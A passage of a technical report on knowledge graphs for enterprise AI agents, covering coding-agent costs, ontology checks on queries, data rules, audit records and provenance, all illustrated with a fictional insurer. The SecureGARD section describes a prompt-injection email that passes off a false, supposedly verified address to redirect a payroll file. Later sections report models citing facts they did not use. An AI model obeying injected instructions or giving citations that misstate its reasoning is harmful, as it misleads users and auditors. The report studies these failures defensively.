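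Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, tested CodeGraph itself and measured money instead of tokens. They combined two agent programs with several models, for eight settings in all, on 300 bug-fixing tasks. CodeGraph produced no clear saving in any setting, and in four it raised the cost by 8% to 28%, more than chance would explain. The share of bugs fixed rose clearly in one setting and changed little in the others.

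As its makers promise, CodeGraph reduced Claude Code's tool calls by 27% to 31%, and the agent re-read much less code. But each CodeGraph result was 8 to 17 times as long as an ordinary search result, so the total number of tokens hardly changed. Claude Code normally hands exploration to helper agents running Haiku 4.5, but with CodeGraph the main model, Sonnet 4.6, did the exploring itself at three times the price per token. The cost rose by 8% on one set of tasks and 12% on the other, though the 8% rise could be due to chance. With the second program, Mini-SWE-Agent, some models queried the graph and then searched the files as usual, so both steps added to the cost.

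The two studies are largely compatible. Sepidband and colleagues instructed the agent to use the maps, gave it no helper agents, and ran everything on one cheap model, so fewer tokens meant a lower cost. Their result shows how much a map can save when it replaces other searching. Hu and colleagues' result is closer to what a company gets when it adds a graph tool to an agent that already has its own way of working.

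Agents may also ignore an optional graph. In a pilot on 20 tasks for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), an agent with a tool for looking up function calls mostly kept using keyword search. In the same study, the graph-based agent LocAgent scored 59.5% at locating faulty code, while Codex, which uses keyword search, scored 83.2%. The paper proposes writing the links into the code as short comments, where a keyword search will find them.

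Better instructions saved more than the graph did. Hu and colleagues found that re-reading code accounted for 5% to 11% of the cost of a task, which limits what better searching can save directly. They wrote seven general rules for the agents, such as stating what they expect to find before searching, reusing what they have already read, and rerunning a test only after something has changed. These rules cut costs by 8% to 42% in six of the eight settings, and the share of bugs fixed fell clearly in only one, by 1.5 points.

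## Checking an agent's queries and actions against the graph

Hu and colleagues' rules for coding agents saved money only to the extent that the models followed them. With a graph, a company can have ordinary software enforce some rules instead, because the graph's relations have fixed names and its ontology specifies what each relation may connect. Software can apply such rules at four points.

| Control | When it acts | Example at the insurer |
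| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions on nodes and edges | Before the search | A marketing agent cannot reach claims |
| Query check | Before the database runs a query | A query in which a claim sold a policy fails |
| Rules on data | Before a new fact enters the graph | A claim without a policy stays out |
| Policies | Before the agent pays, sends or changes anything | A payment waits until someone has verified the bank account |

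### Permissions before the search

Most companies restrict who may open a folder or a table, and in a graph they can restrict access to single nodes and relations. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) formalizes such limits. Software looks for the smallest part of the graph that is enough for the request, and every node and edge in it must be permitted for the requester's role and purpose. Edges need their own check because a link can be more sensitive than the things it joins. The insurer might let its marketing agent see Tom Vale and house H-4 but not the RENTED edge between them, which reveals where he lived.

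*ObjectGraph* (2026), a file format for documents that agents read, sets the permitted roles on index entries as well as on nodes, so an agent never learns that a forbidden node exists. This protects secrets but can hide that an answer is incomplete. If an agent is allowed to see only two of the three claims on H-4, it will report two, and the person asking won't know that one is missing. The software could add a note that it withheld some results, at least for staff who are allowed to know this.

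The filter has to run before the ranking. If PageRank runs over the whole graph and software removes forbidden passages afterwards, nodes the person may not see still affect the order of the remaining passages. Filtering first is fast for this kind of search. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026), a filtered walk over HippoRAG 2 graphs took about a twentieth of a second.

Methods that answer from summaries take more work to protect, because a summary can include facts that only some readers are allowed to see. In the same study, regrouping a graph's nodes for one party took milliseconds, but typically 83% of the resulting groups didn't match any group in the full graph. Writing new summaries for those groups took about 46 model calls per party. At that rate, an insurer with 20 roles would need about 920 calls, and more whenever the graph changed.

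### One query that fails and one that passes

Suppose someone asks who sold the policy behind claim C-9, and the agent writes this:

```
MATCH (c:Claim {id: 'C-9'})-[:SOLD]->(p:Policy)
RETURN p
```

The insurer's ontology specifies that SOLD runs from a salesperson to a policy. Software can look up that rule, determine that a claim is not a kind of salesperson, and reject the query before the database runs it. It can also return a reason, such as "SOLD must start at a salesperson, but c is a claim", which the agent can use to try again.

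Now suppose the agent is asked who sold P-17 and confuses two relations:

```
MATCH (a:Person)-[:HOLDS]->(p:Policy {id: 'P-17'})
RETURN a
```

HOLDS runs from a person to a policy, so the query passes and returns Ana Ruiz, the customer. Nothing in the ontology shows that the question was about the seller. If the agent had written Salesperson instead of Person, the query would still have passed, since salespeople are people. But it would have returned nothing, since Ana Ruiz isn't a salesperson, and the empty result would at least have suggested that something was wrong.

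Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, built a check of this kind for the ACME insurance questions. GPT-4 writes a SPARQL query, and the software replaces its unknowns with placeholders to turn it into a small graph. The software then applies eight fixed rules, of which six check the relations for conflicts with the ontology and two reject output that consists of internal identifiers, which mean nothing to a business user. When a rule finds a fault, the software fills in a sentence explaining it.

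In one of their examples, the relation soldByAgent, which runs from a policy to an agent, is written the wrong way round. In a subtler example, models tend to link a claim straight to the policy, as most people would. The check rejects this because, in the ACME ontology, a claim is against a detail of the policy's coverage, which in turn belongs to the policy.

GPT-4 then receives the query and the list of faults, and rewrites the query. The cycle repeats until the query passes or three attempts have failed. After a third failure, the system answers "unknown". Across all the questions, it answered 72.55% correctly, 19.44% incorrectly and 8% with "unknown". It gave wrong answers to 10.46% of the simple questions that needed few tables and 30.97% of the complex questions that needed many.

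Allemang and Sequeda compare the 72.55% with the 42.88% of runs in which the first query passed the check and was correct. A better baseline is probably their 2023 test, in which the same model and prompt were correct 54.2% of the time with no check. Against that baseline, the gain is about 18 points instead of 30. Part of the difference between 42.88% and 54.2% could come from correct queries that the check rejected, but they did not count how many there were. Their employer at the time, data.world, built the check into a product.

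The repair prompt contains neither the question nor the ontology, on the assumption that the faulty query already reflects the question. The repaired query can therefore be valid but answer a different question. For example, a model told that a claim can't sell a policy might change SOLD to FILED UNDER, which returns P-17 instead of the seller. The check also ignores filters, so a query for the wrong year passes.

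### What an ontology catches

A check can also reject good queries. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Its main test used UniProt, a public protein database, and the researchers registered their main comparisons before seeing any test answers. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open-weight models, answered 210 questions three times each. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that software could check. The researchers also planted faults in correct queries, producing 9,753 faulty queries whose answers had changed, and used 3,630 correct queries for comparison.

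The tested ontologies came from three sources. UniProt's experts wrote and published one. Software derived another from a summary of the data, permitting any combination of kinds and relations that occurs at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rest from the same summary and some examples. For three of its drafts, the names were replaced with meaningless codes to give the model fewer cues for recalling the published ontology.

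| Check | Agents' wrong answers flagged | Agents' right answers flagged | Planted faults flagged | Correct queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-written ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Model-written, names hidden | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55% to 56% | 1.2% to 1.3% |
| Model-written, names visible | 6.7% to 43.4% | 3.2% to 24.3% | 55% to 70% | 1.2% to 29.4% |
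| No ontology; retry if the query returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0% |

The expert-written ontology flagged right answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones. Only 15.5% of the agents' answers were wrong, so out of a thousand answers it would flag about 29 wrong ones and 142 right ones. Flagging answers at random would have been nearly as precise. The data-derived ontology was more precise but missed more than 90% of the wrong answers.

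The planted faults make every check look better than it is on real mistakes. Most of them produce an empty result, so simply retrying after one catches 79.2% of them, more than any single ontology does. Real agents' wrong answers nearly always return something plausible. The kind of fault matters even more:

| Planted fault | Query returns nothing | Expert-written | Data-derived | Model-written, names hidden |
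| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A name that doesn't exist | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| A thing or relation of the wrong kind | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| A different thing of the same kind | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0% |
| A changed meaning, such as the largest value for the smallest | 41.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last four columns give the share of each fault that a method would detect. The insurer's query about P-71 instead of P-17 belongs in the third row, and checking against an ontology almost never detects it. Using HOLDS instead of SOLD is just as hard to detect. Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate this with a query that answers "Who founded Dublin?" with the people born there. When two people examined 64 of the real wrong answers that the checks had missed, they most often agreed that the query had followed a wrong path through the graph or used a wrong filter.

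The false alarms come from ontologies that don't match their data. UniProt's ontology declares one property to be a decimal number, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. Rhea, a graph of chemical reactions, uses four properties at least 15,000 times each without declaring them. If the insurer started recording WITNESS TO edges before anyone added the relation to the ontology, the check would reject every correct query about witnesses.

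Some false alarms arise because software can use a rule either to infer new facts or to check existing ones. Suppose the graph lists Agent 2 only as an employee, and a rule says "SOLD starts at a salesperson." Under an ordinary ontology, software can infer from Agent 2's sale that Agent 2 is a salesperson, but if the rule is treated as a constraint, the sale is an error. On the expert-written ontology, the rules about which kinds a relation may connect were no more precise than random flags, while the checks for undeclared names and wrong kinds did somewhat better.

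Expert-curated ontologies did worse on other graphs. On a private graph of nearly a billion triples, the curated ontology flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers from six models. After a specialist spent three hours matching 115 of its terms to the names in the data, it flagged 70% to 85%. The ontology derived from the data flagged almost none.

That doesn't make a data-derived ontology a better authority on what the data should contain. A check against it can't flag anything that occurs five times in the graph. If careless extraction had produced five claims recorded as selling policies, the ontology would permit a sixth. The planted faults also came from the same summary of the data as the ontology, which favored the ontology. An insurer could use the summary to find gaps in its own ontology, and decide case by case which of the two is wrong.

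When agents retried after a flag from the expert-written ontology, they corrected 28 of 99 wrong answers and made 5 of about 480 right ones wrong. These retries typically used 66,000 tokens each. Simply asking "Please re-check your answer" worked about as well overall as giving a specific reason, so the explanations that Allemang and Sequeda's method depends on may matter less with current models.

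The team also ran Allemang and Sequeda's rules on the new answers. All eight together flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the right ones, probably because the test required identifiers as answers, which two of the rules forbid. The six rules about relations flagged 34.8% of the wrong answers and 22.1% of the right ones, which is better than random but much worse than a buyer might expect from the 2024 result.

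A language model judge that read both the question and the query caught 40.3% of the wrong answers and flagged 16.2% of the right ones. It was the best detector here, but when the agents acted on its flags, they corrected 40 wrong answers and made 83 right ones wrong. Its flags would be more useful for choosing which answers a person reviews.

It also helps to use different ontologies for the prompt and the check. The share of wrong answers caught by the expert-written ontology was 14 percentage points lower when the agent had that ontology in its prompt than when it had the data-derived one. Putting the data-derived ontology in the prompt and checking against the expert-written one raised accuracy on UniProt by one point after a retry. On the other graphs, the gain was smaller or the retry lowered accuracy.

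### Rules on data before a write

An agent that adds facts to a graph can spoil it for every later user. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) is W3C's standard for rules that an RDF graph must satisfy. This rule, which SHACL calls a shape, requires each claim to have exactly one policy:

```
:ClaimShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :Claim ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path :filedUnder ;
    sh:class :Policy ;
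    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:maxCount 1
  ] .
```

A validator checks every claim against the shape and lists the violations. It reports an error if a claim has no policy, whereas software that reasons from an ontology would normally infer that a policy exists but has not been recorded.

Several systems return the list of violations to the model. *OntoLogX* (2025), which turns computer security logs into a graph, sends a prompt that names the errors and asks for specific corrections. If the model can't produce a valid graph within the allowed attempts, the system stores an empty one. That keeps invalid facts out but also discards any true ones in the same log entry. The insurer would do better to queue a failed letter for a person to review.

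*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) repeats the cycle of checking and repair until no violations remain. In one case the graph described a model's pre-training without naming the data set used, and the repairing model added the missing triple after consulting the original sources. The repairing model needs access to those sources because a shape can require that a data set be present but can't check whether it is the right one, and a model told to fill a gap may invent something.

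Software can also apply the rules while the agent is writing facts. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, turned chemistry ontologies into a set of tools and made these the only way to create or change facts. When a call breaks a rule, the tool returns the reason so that the agent can correct the call. In tests on 30 papers about making one class of materials, this feedback led to more complete records of the steps. At the insurer, a tool for filing claims would require a policy and reject a house entered in its place.

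### Policies before an action

Companies write policies for people, so the policies must be translated into rules that software can run. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) uses a language model to classify each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or none of these, and to express it in formal logic. Fixed rules then convert the logic into a SHACL shape. An obligation requires at least one edge of a given type, a prohibition allows none, and a permission only produces a note. An "overrides" link connects two rules when one is an exception to the other, but other software must apply the exception.

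The team tested it on a university's policies, which yielded 443 rules. The system translated 351 of them (79.2%) by way of formal logic, and the model wrote SHACL directly for the rest. F1 was 0.866 on a sample of 69 shapes. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, average F1 for the classification fell from 0.810 to 0.370. The software misclassified nearly all permissions, because leases express them as "shall be entitled" and it had learned to treat "shall" as a sign of obligation. Insurance contracts use the same phrase, so the insurer might end up with a rule that obliges Ana Ruiz to claim.

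Once the rules exist, software can consult them before each action. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads. The software translates each tool call into a general action, such as sending a file, so the same rule covers every mail program. The ontology specifies which states an action requires, which it creates or ends, and which lookups can confirm them. The software then classifies the action as ready, waiting or forbidden.

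In their example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An attacker's email supplies a false address and claims someone has already verified it. The rule for sending files requires a verified recipient, and text in an email doesn't count as verification, so the software holds the call. The agent then looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, so the software blocks the call. The insurer could apply the same rule to an email giving new bank details for claim C-9.

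Xiong and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks with two models. No attack succeeded in any setting, but the agents usually completed fewer ordinary tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Tasks completed without attacks, no defense | Same, with SecureGARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 27.3% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, ASB | 49.1% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
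| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 50.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 2.8% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 10.5% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 2.2% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

In the last row, the agent lost almost two thirds of its useful work to stop attacks that succeeded 2.2% of the time. That loss may be acceptable when the agent makes payments but not when it drafts letters.

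The ontology also accounts for only part of the protection. The system altered what the agent read from its tools in 421 of 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o mini. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in 38 runs and carried one out in 26, though none completed the attack. With the reasoning about required states switched off, attacks succeeded in only 0.21% of runs. Removing a simpler rule, that any change must serve the user's original request, raised the success rate to 1.7%. With no successful attacks in 477 runs, the full system's true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

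Systems differ in how they treat missing information. *OntoAct* (2026) blocks an action that violates a condition or a prohibition, but doesn't block one just because a reading is missing. SecureGARD makes such an action wait. Waiting makes sense before an insurer pays a claim, but an agent looking for a plumber's phone number can reasonably go ahead.

Another approach is to remove forbidden options before the agent chooses. In *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe an expense of 42,000 yuan that needs approval. A condition stored with the graph rules out some approvers, so the system copies the graph, deletes those approvers' nodes and logs each deletion. It then looks for the shortest route to the finance chief through the 14 nodes that remain of the original 17. An agent can't send the expense to a barred approver, whereas it might overlook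 the same rule in a prompt.

Zhu and colleagues at Yonyou, a business software company, trained a model for this procedure. It got 93.8% of answers right, compared with about 80% for two general models. Their graphs were synthetic, mostly with 20 to 30 nodes. The tests also stated the conditions in the text of each request, so they didn't test whether the system could find those conditions in the graph, a step that a real company would depend on.

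### Agents that interpret policies

Some policies call for judgment, and an agent may have to work out what they require. Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, built graphs from the EU's AI Act, a US risk management framework and a list of security risks in language model software. They asked five models 42 questions, from definitions to whether a piece of code complies with a clause. GPT-4.1 mini scored all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 5.

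All five models did better with a graph, by 0.17 to 0.55 points. The gains were largest on definitions and details, for which the graph supplied exact quotations. For three of the five models, an open ontology, in which the model made up its own kinds and relations, matched or beat one based on a formal standard. The formal ontology may still be easier to share between systems, but the test didn't measure that.

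The baseline models had no documents, while the graph versions received the original passages as well as the graph. The gains therefore show that access to the policy text helps, but not that a graph supplies it better than passage retrieval would.

The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved on simple lookups but got worse on questions that required exploring the graph. On questions across several policies, its word-matching score fell from 0.87 to 0.71 with the open graph. When it explored, it averaged half a piece of evidence per question, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5 mini. Baldwin and Ghanavati conclude that below some level of ability, a model should receive search results directly. But gpt-oss, with 20 billion parameters, gathered just as little evidence and still scored higher with the graph, so the size below which exploring lowers scores is uncertain.

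In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) set agents a harder task, an audit under IT-Grundschutz, the German government's information security standard. They used a fictional manufacturer, RecPlast. The agency responsible for the standard has published a complete expert audit of RecPlast, with 134 assets, 881 dependencies between them and verdicts on 3,497 requirements. Agents on five models worked through the audit with a knowledge graph built from the company's documents.

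The best F1 was 52.3% for finding the assets and 53.8% for the dependencies between them. The models often added links that are common in IT but absent from the documents. Missing links do more damage, because under the standard a server inherits the protection level of the most critical process that relies on it. Fixed code calculated that level, but if the graph lacks the link from the process to the server, the result is too low even though the code works correctly.

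The agents did worst on the final verdicts, and even the best of them, GPT-4.1, got only 32% right. The experts had marked 2,854 of the requirements as met, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 82%. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, compared with 97 in the reference. Muth and Margraf found that the agents could locate a relevant passage but couldn't tell whether it only mentioned a security measure or proved that the company had carried it out. At the insurer, a manual that requires two people to approve large payments doesn't prove that two people approved a particular payment.

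All five models were small or old by late 2026, so stronger ones would probably do better. But the reference case is tidier than most companies' files, and a better model can't find evidence of a measure in documents that contain none. Muth and Margraf recommend that agents propose assets and evidence, and that an auditor confirm each step before the next begins.

### What passes every check

A false fact can satisfy all of these controls. Suppose the insurer pays the last part of a claim only after someone has repaired the house, and careless extraction has turned "has not repaired it" into the triple "Leo Park REPAIRED H-4". The claims agent is allowed to read that edge, its query uses the relation correctly, and the triple broke no rule when it entered the graph. The triple meets the payment policy's condition, so the insurer pays. For expensive actions, the policy could require a second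 source, such as the plumber's invoice, or require a person to read the sentence the triple came from.

Catching a valid query that answers the wrong question requires comparing the query with the question. The judging model in Orzechowski and colleagues' study caught all 41 planted changes of meaning it saw. No ontology that had hidden names, was written by experts or was derived from data caught them all. For a simple case, showing the user the query in words may be enough. Someone who asked who sold P-17 would notice the mistake if the answer were headed "People who hold policy P-17".

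The controls also miss any action that bypasses them. An agent with a database password can change a table without a SHACL check, and one with a general mail program can send a file without the recipient check. A company that falls back on direct SQL for questions outside its semantic layer, as Ganz and Perigaud suggest, loses the ontology check, and the permissions too unless the database enforces them itself. The insurer should therefore keep the passwords in the checking software and give the agent only tools that go through it.

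## Recording what an agent knew and why it acted

Suppose the insurer does pay the last part of claim C-9 because its graph contains the false triple "Leo Park REPAIRED H-4". Six months later, an auditor asks why it paid. The payment passed every check at the time, so the auditor has only the records the insurer kept to work from.

### A record of one payment

A complete record of the payment has at least nine parts:

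| Part | Entry for claim C-9 | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | "Can we pay the last part of C-9?", from the claims desk | Check that the agent answered what staff asked |
| Graph version | Version 418, 12 March 2026 | Rerun the query on the same facts |
| Query | Who has a REPAIRED edge to H-4? | Judge whether it fits the question |
| Triples returned | Leo Park REPAIRED H-4 | Compare them with the answer |
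| Source passage | Letter 118: "has looked at the pipe but has not repaired it" | Discover that the triple is false |
| Policy version | Payment rules, version 7 | Check which rule applied that day |
| Model | Name, version, settings and everything it read | Repeat the request |
| Answer | "Pay. Leo Park has repaired the house." | Compare it with the triples and the rule |
| Approver | Claims manager, 12 March, 14:05 | Ask the person responsible |

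Only the source passage shows the mistake. The rest of the record looks sound, because the query fits the question, the triple satisfies the payment rule and the manager had the authority to approve. The record should also include the graph version, because if someone has since corrected the triple, an auditor who searches today's graph will find no reason for the payment.

The insurer should store the answer rather than rely on running the model again. In *DNative-Twin*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 cases from a travel-permit log to two models, five times each. The rate of exact repetition was 87% for a DeepSeek model and 96% for a Kimi model.

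People who oversee AI in companies want more than these nine parts. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. Of the executives, 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave that rating to safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. The interviewees also wanted to know who the user was, how the agent proved its identity and which permissions were active when the agent made a decision.

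Permissions belong in the record because an agent often runs with the access rights of the person who built it. One healthcare interviewee described how a colleague without access to patient data could get it through an agent built by someone with access. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and respondents could rate something as critical without giving anything up. The interviews are more useful than the percentages because the interviewees named specific things to log.

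### Attaching sources to facts

To trace the triple back to letter 118, the auditor needs provenance, the record of where a fact came from, when, and through which steps. A property graph can store the letter's number on the REPAIRED edge. In RDF, the builder can put the facts from letter 118 into a named graph, which is a set of triples with its own identifier, and then write further triples about that graph.

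Those further triples usually follow PROV, a vocabulary that the W3C published in 2013. PROV describes entities, such as a letter or a set of triples; activities, such as one run of the extraction software; and agents, meaning anyone or anything that bears responsibility, such as a claims manager or a program.

```
:facts118 { :LeoPark :repaired :H-4 . }

:facts118 prov:wasDerivedFrom    :letter118 ;
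          prov:wasGeneratedBy    :run52 .
:run52    prov:used              :letter118 ;
          prov:wasAssociatedWith :extractionModel .
```

The lines below the first one record that run 52 of the extraction model produced these facts from letter 118. A query can then return each fact together with the named graph that holds it:

```
SELECT ?who ?source WHERE {
  GRAPH ?source { ?who :repaired :H-4 }
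}
```

If the plumber later sends an invoice for a real repair, the same triple will appear in two named graphs. The insurer can then delete the faulty facts from the letter and keep the one from the invoice. A named graph for each document doesn't identify the sentence a fact came from, so the builder also has to store that sentence or its position. PROV provides a standard way to record all this, but it can't establish that run 52 read the letter correctly.

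### Versions that nobody can change unnoticed

The record also needs the payment rules as they stood on 12 March. ContextNest, the document layer that Sulpovar and colleagues tested against outdated policies, was designed for this. Each document is either a draft or published, and agents can read only published ones. In its "governed" mode, someone other than the author must approve each version. Unless the insurer turns this mode on, ContextNest approves every new document automatically.

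Each document has a stable address that leads to its latest published version. Adding "#empty-houses" to the address of the payment rules leads to that section alone. Whenever someone publishes a document, a numbered checkpoint is made that lists the current version of every published document. Adding "@12" to an address leads to the version in force at checkpoint 12. An auditor can therefore recover the whole collection as it was on the day of a decision.

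A hash chain protects the history. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the text gives a different fingerprint. ContextNest calculates one for each version *n* like this:

```
chain[n] = SHA-256( chain[n−1] : content[n] : version[n] : editor[n] : time[n] )
```

Here content[n] is itself a fingerprint of the text. Each version's fingerprint is computed partly from the previous version's, so if a clerk quietly alters version 7 of the payment rules, the recorded fingerprints of version 7 and every later version no longer match. Changing the editor's name or the date has the same effect.

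Because anyone can calculate SHA-256, a person who can write to the store can change both the text and the fingerprints, as Sulpovar and colleagues concede. A clerk who recalculated the entire chain and the checkpoints would leave no visible break. The insurer could guard against this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to its auditor, who would notice if the history no longer matched it.

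ContextNest also logs each delivery of a document to an agent, with its address, version, checkpoint, author, last edit and time of access. For live data from another system, it logs the tools called and a fingerprint of the result. The fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't be used to rebuild lost data, so an optional holding area keeps the data itself. Sulpovar and colleagues write that this would let an auditor see the evidence six months later. But the default retention period is 30 days, so the data on C-9 would be gone by then unless someone had pinned or approved it.

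Their definition of traceability also requires the log to identify "exactly the context that informed" an answer, but a log of the context delivered to the model can show only what the model received, not which parts influenced the answer.

ContextNest is working software, and Sulpovar and colleagues have run small tests of outdated versions and repeated searches. They have scheduled but not yet run a test of tamper detection, in which they plan to attack a store in six ways. They expect to detect five of the attacks every time because of how the chain works. The sixth is a coordinated change to two related histories.

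### When a decision can be reconstructed

Even many logs may not show how the events they record are connected. Pang and colleagues describe two runs of a purchasing agent that both end in "approve", though the company would want to defend only the first purchase. In the first run, the agent reads a current warning about the supplier, the budget check succeeds and an authorized manager signs off. In the second, the warning is out of date, the budget check times out and someone informally overrides the process.

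They propose storing each decision as a graph and define when software can reconstruct it. For a committed action *a*, such as the payment on C-9, the definition comes to this:

```
Recon(a) = 1 if and only if
   for every required kind of antecedent, the graph
      contains one that leads to a
   and the outcome of a is recorded or marked as pending
   and every constraint on time, version, scope and path holds
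```

The required antecedents, with what each would be for C-9 in parentheses, are the thing decided about (the claim), a piece of evidence (letter 118), a policy rule or other item of knowledge (the payment rules), an agent or tool call (the agent's query), an authorized actor (the claims manager), and that actor's grant of authority (the manager's payment limit).

The constraints distinguish a valid rule from an applicable one. For example, version 7 of the payment rules may be current but apply only to payments below a certain amount. The definition also distinguishes the agent's recommendation from the commitment that puts it into effect. If the manager rejects the recommendation, the graph records a review but no commitment. If the insurer lets the agent pay small claims on its own, the graph must record the authority it was granted in advance.

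The false payment on C-9 meets all these conditions. Pang and colleagues accept that a reconstructable decision can be wrong, because judging correctness requires separate evidence.

Their tests suggest that ordinary business logs lack much of the information such a record needs. The team converted public logs of purchases and travel permits into decision graphs, but had to add prompts, grants of authority and machine-readable rules on scope, which the logs didn't contain. With these additions, all 3,371 commitments that could be checked in the purchasing log passed. In the travel log, removing the added policy layer cut the share of decisions traceable to a policy version from 100% to zero. An insurer that starts with its existing logs would be missing the same information.

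Failed tool calls need to be recorded too. The team planted 40 cases in which a tool timed out, and software that compared only the decision graphs classified all 40 as harmless. In another experiment, with 90 unresolved cases, the software recognized none from the graph alone, 60 when it also had the state of the tools, and all 90 when it had the results of verification checks. The last figure is unsurprising, because the team supplied those results. Still, if the claims agent's search for the plumber's invoice had timed out, a record without the timeout would make it look as though the agent had never searched.

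### Context graphs and missing reasons

None of this explains why a manager made an exception. In December 2025, Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of the investment firm Foundation Capital proposed the context graph, a knowledge graph that also stores decisions, the rules applied and the reasons given. According to *Context Graphs* (2026), a summary of their essay, companies keep good records of customers and stock but don't record the exceptions, precedents and approvals that connect data to action. Gupta and Garg distinguish decision traces, which record what happened, from rules about what should happen.

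The insurer may have a rule that limits cover for empty houses. A decision trace would record that the claims manager waived the limit for C-9 because the tenant had left only ten days before the pipe burst. The next time a pipe bursts in an empty house, an agent could find this precedent and show it to the manager.

Others use "context graph" more loosely. The graph in *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (Kumar, 2026) tracks changes, such as a contract about to expire, and alerts the right person, but its schema has no place for the reasons behind a decision. A buyer should therefore ask what a vendor's "context graph" stores. Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* objects that the idea is not new, because many disciplines have long been building pieces of this graph.

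A more serious objection is that most of the reasons don't exist in any system. Distributed Thoughts' blog reply *The Upstream Problem* describes context graphs as "starving" in its title. The claims manager may settle the exception in a phone call and then click "approve", so the software never captures the reason. The insurer could require people to enter a reason, but they would do so after deciding and might choose whichever reason looks best to an auditor. An agent that later treated those entries as precedent would learn the official explanations instead of the real ones.

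Inferring an agent's reasons from logs afterwards doesn't look promising either. Pang and colleagues had two differently prompted language models label 20 travel cases from the text of the event log alone, and the labels agreed only 55% of the time. The sample is tiny, but labeling recorded events should be easier than inferring a motive.

Context graphs look more feasible for decisions that agents make, because software can log each step as it happens. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees thought such traces were more valuable than ordinary logs because they show the reasoning behind a decision. The traces show this only if the model bases its answer on the facts it retrieved and its written reasoning is its real reasoning. Researchers have tested both conditions.

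### Whether the answer follows from the facts

A log can list the triples a model received, but the model may have answered from memory. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested this with 125 questions about Wikidata and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Each question came with about 50 triples. A strict version of the prompt told the model to use only those facts and to cite the triples behind its answer.

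On average, 85% of the cited triples matched triples in the prompt. The rest were distorted or invented, or the scoring software failed to recognize them. Canedo first scored citations in Cypher at 69%, then found that a flaw in the scoring had caused much of the shortfall and corrected the figure to 84%. Turtle, a compact way of writing RDF, produced the most accurate answers of the seven formats tested but the least accurate citations.

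Canedo then replaced each set of triples with one from an unrelated question. These are the F1 scores of the answers:

| What the model received | Strict instruction | Free to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right triples | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Triples from another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

With the freer instruction, the models still answered many questions correctly from irrelevant triples. They scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others, so the correct answers came almost entirely from memory. Canedo reports that the models did not signal that the triples were wrong. An auditor would see a correct answer beside a list of retrieved facts and might reasonably assume that the answer came from those facts.

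The strict instruction nearly eliminated such answers. Whether it makes answers worse when the triples are right is unknown, because the two instructions produced answers in different formats that Canedo's scoring could not compare fairly. The strict version is probably still the better choice for an insurer. A model can't have learned in training who repaired H-4, but it may have learned what other insurers' policies typically allow for empty houses, and it may apply that instead of the insurer's own rule without saying so.

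Passage retrieval has a similar problem, because a model may write an answer first and then cite whichever passage looks close enough. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did not help, and one of the three models trained this way did slightly worse than the model it came from.

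Canedo's 15% and Khan and Bhuyan's one in seven are similar figures for different faults. Software can catch a citation of a triple that was never in the prompt by comparing the cited triples with those in the prompt, but it can't catch a citation of a real passage that the model didn't use, because the passage is in the prompt and may even support the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. According to *Cited but Unused* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced its citations through a process that ran in parallel to the one that produced the answer.

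An auditor could apply the causal definition by removing "Leo Park REPAIRED H-4" from the logged prompt and asking the model again. If the model still recommends payment, that triple probably wasn't the reason, although another fact in the prompt could have been enough by itself. Running this test several times would allow for variation between the model's answers.

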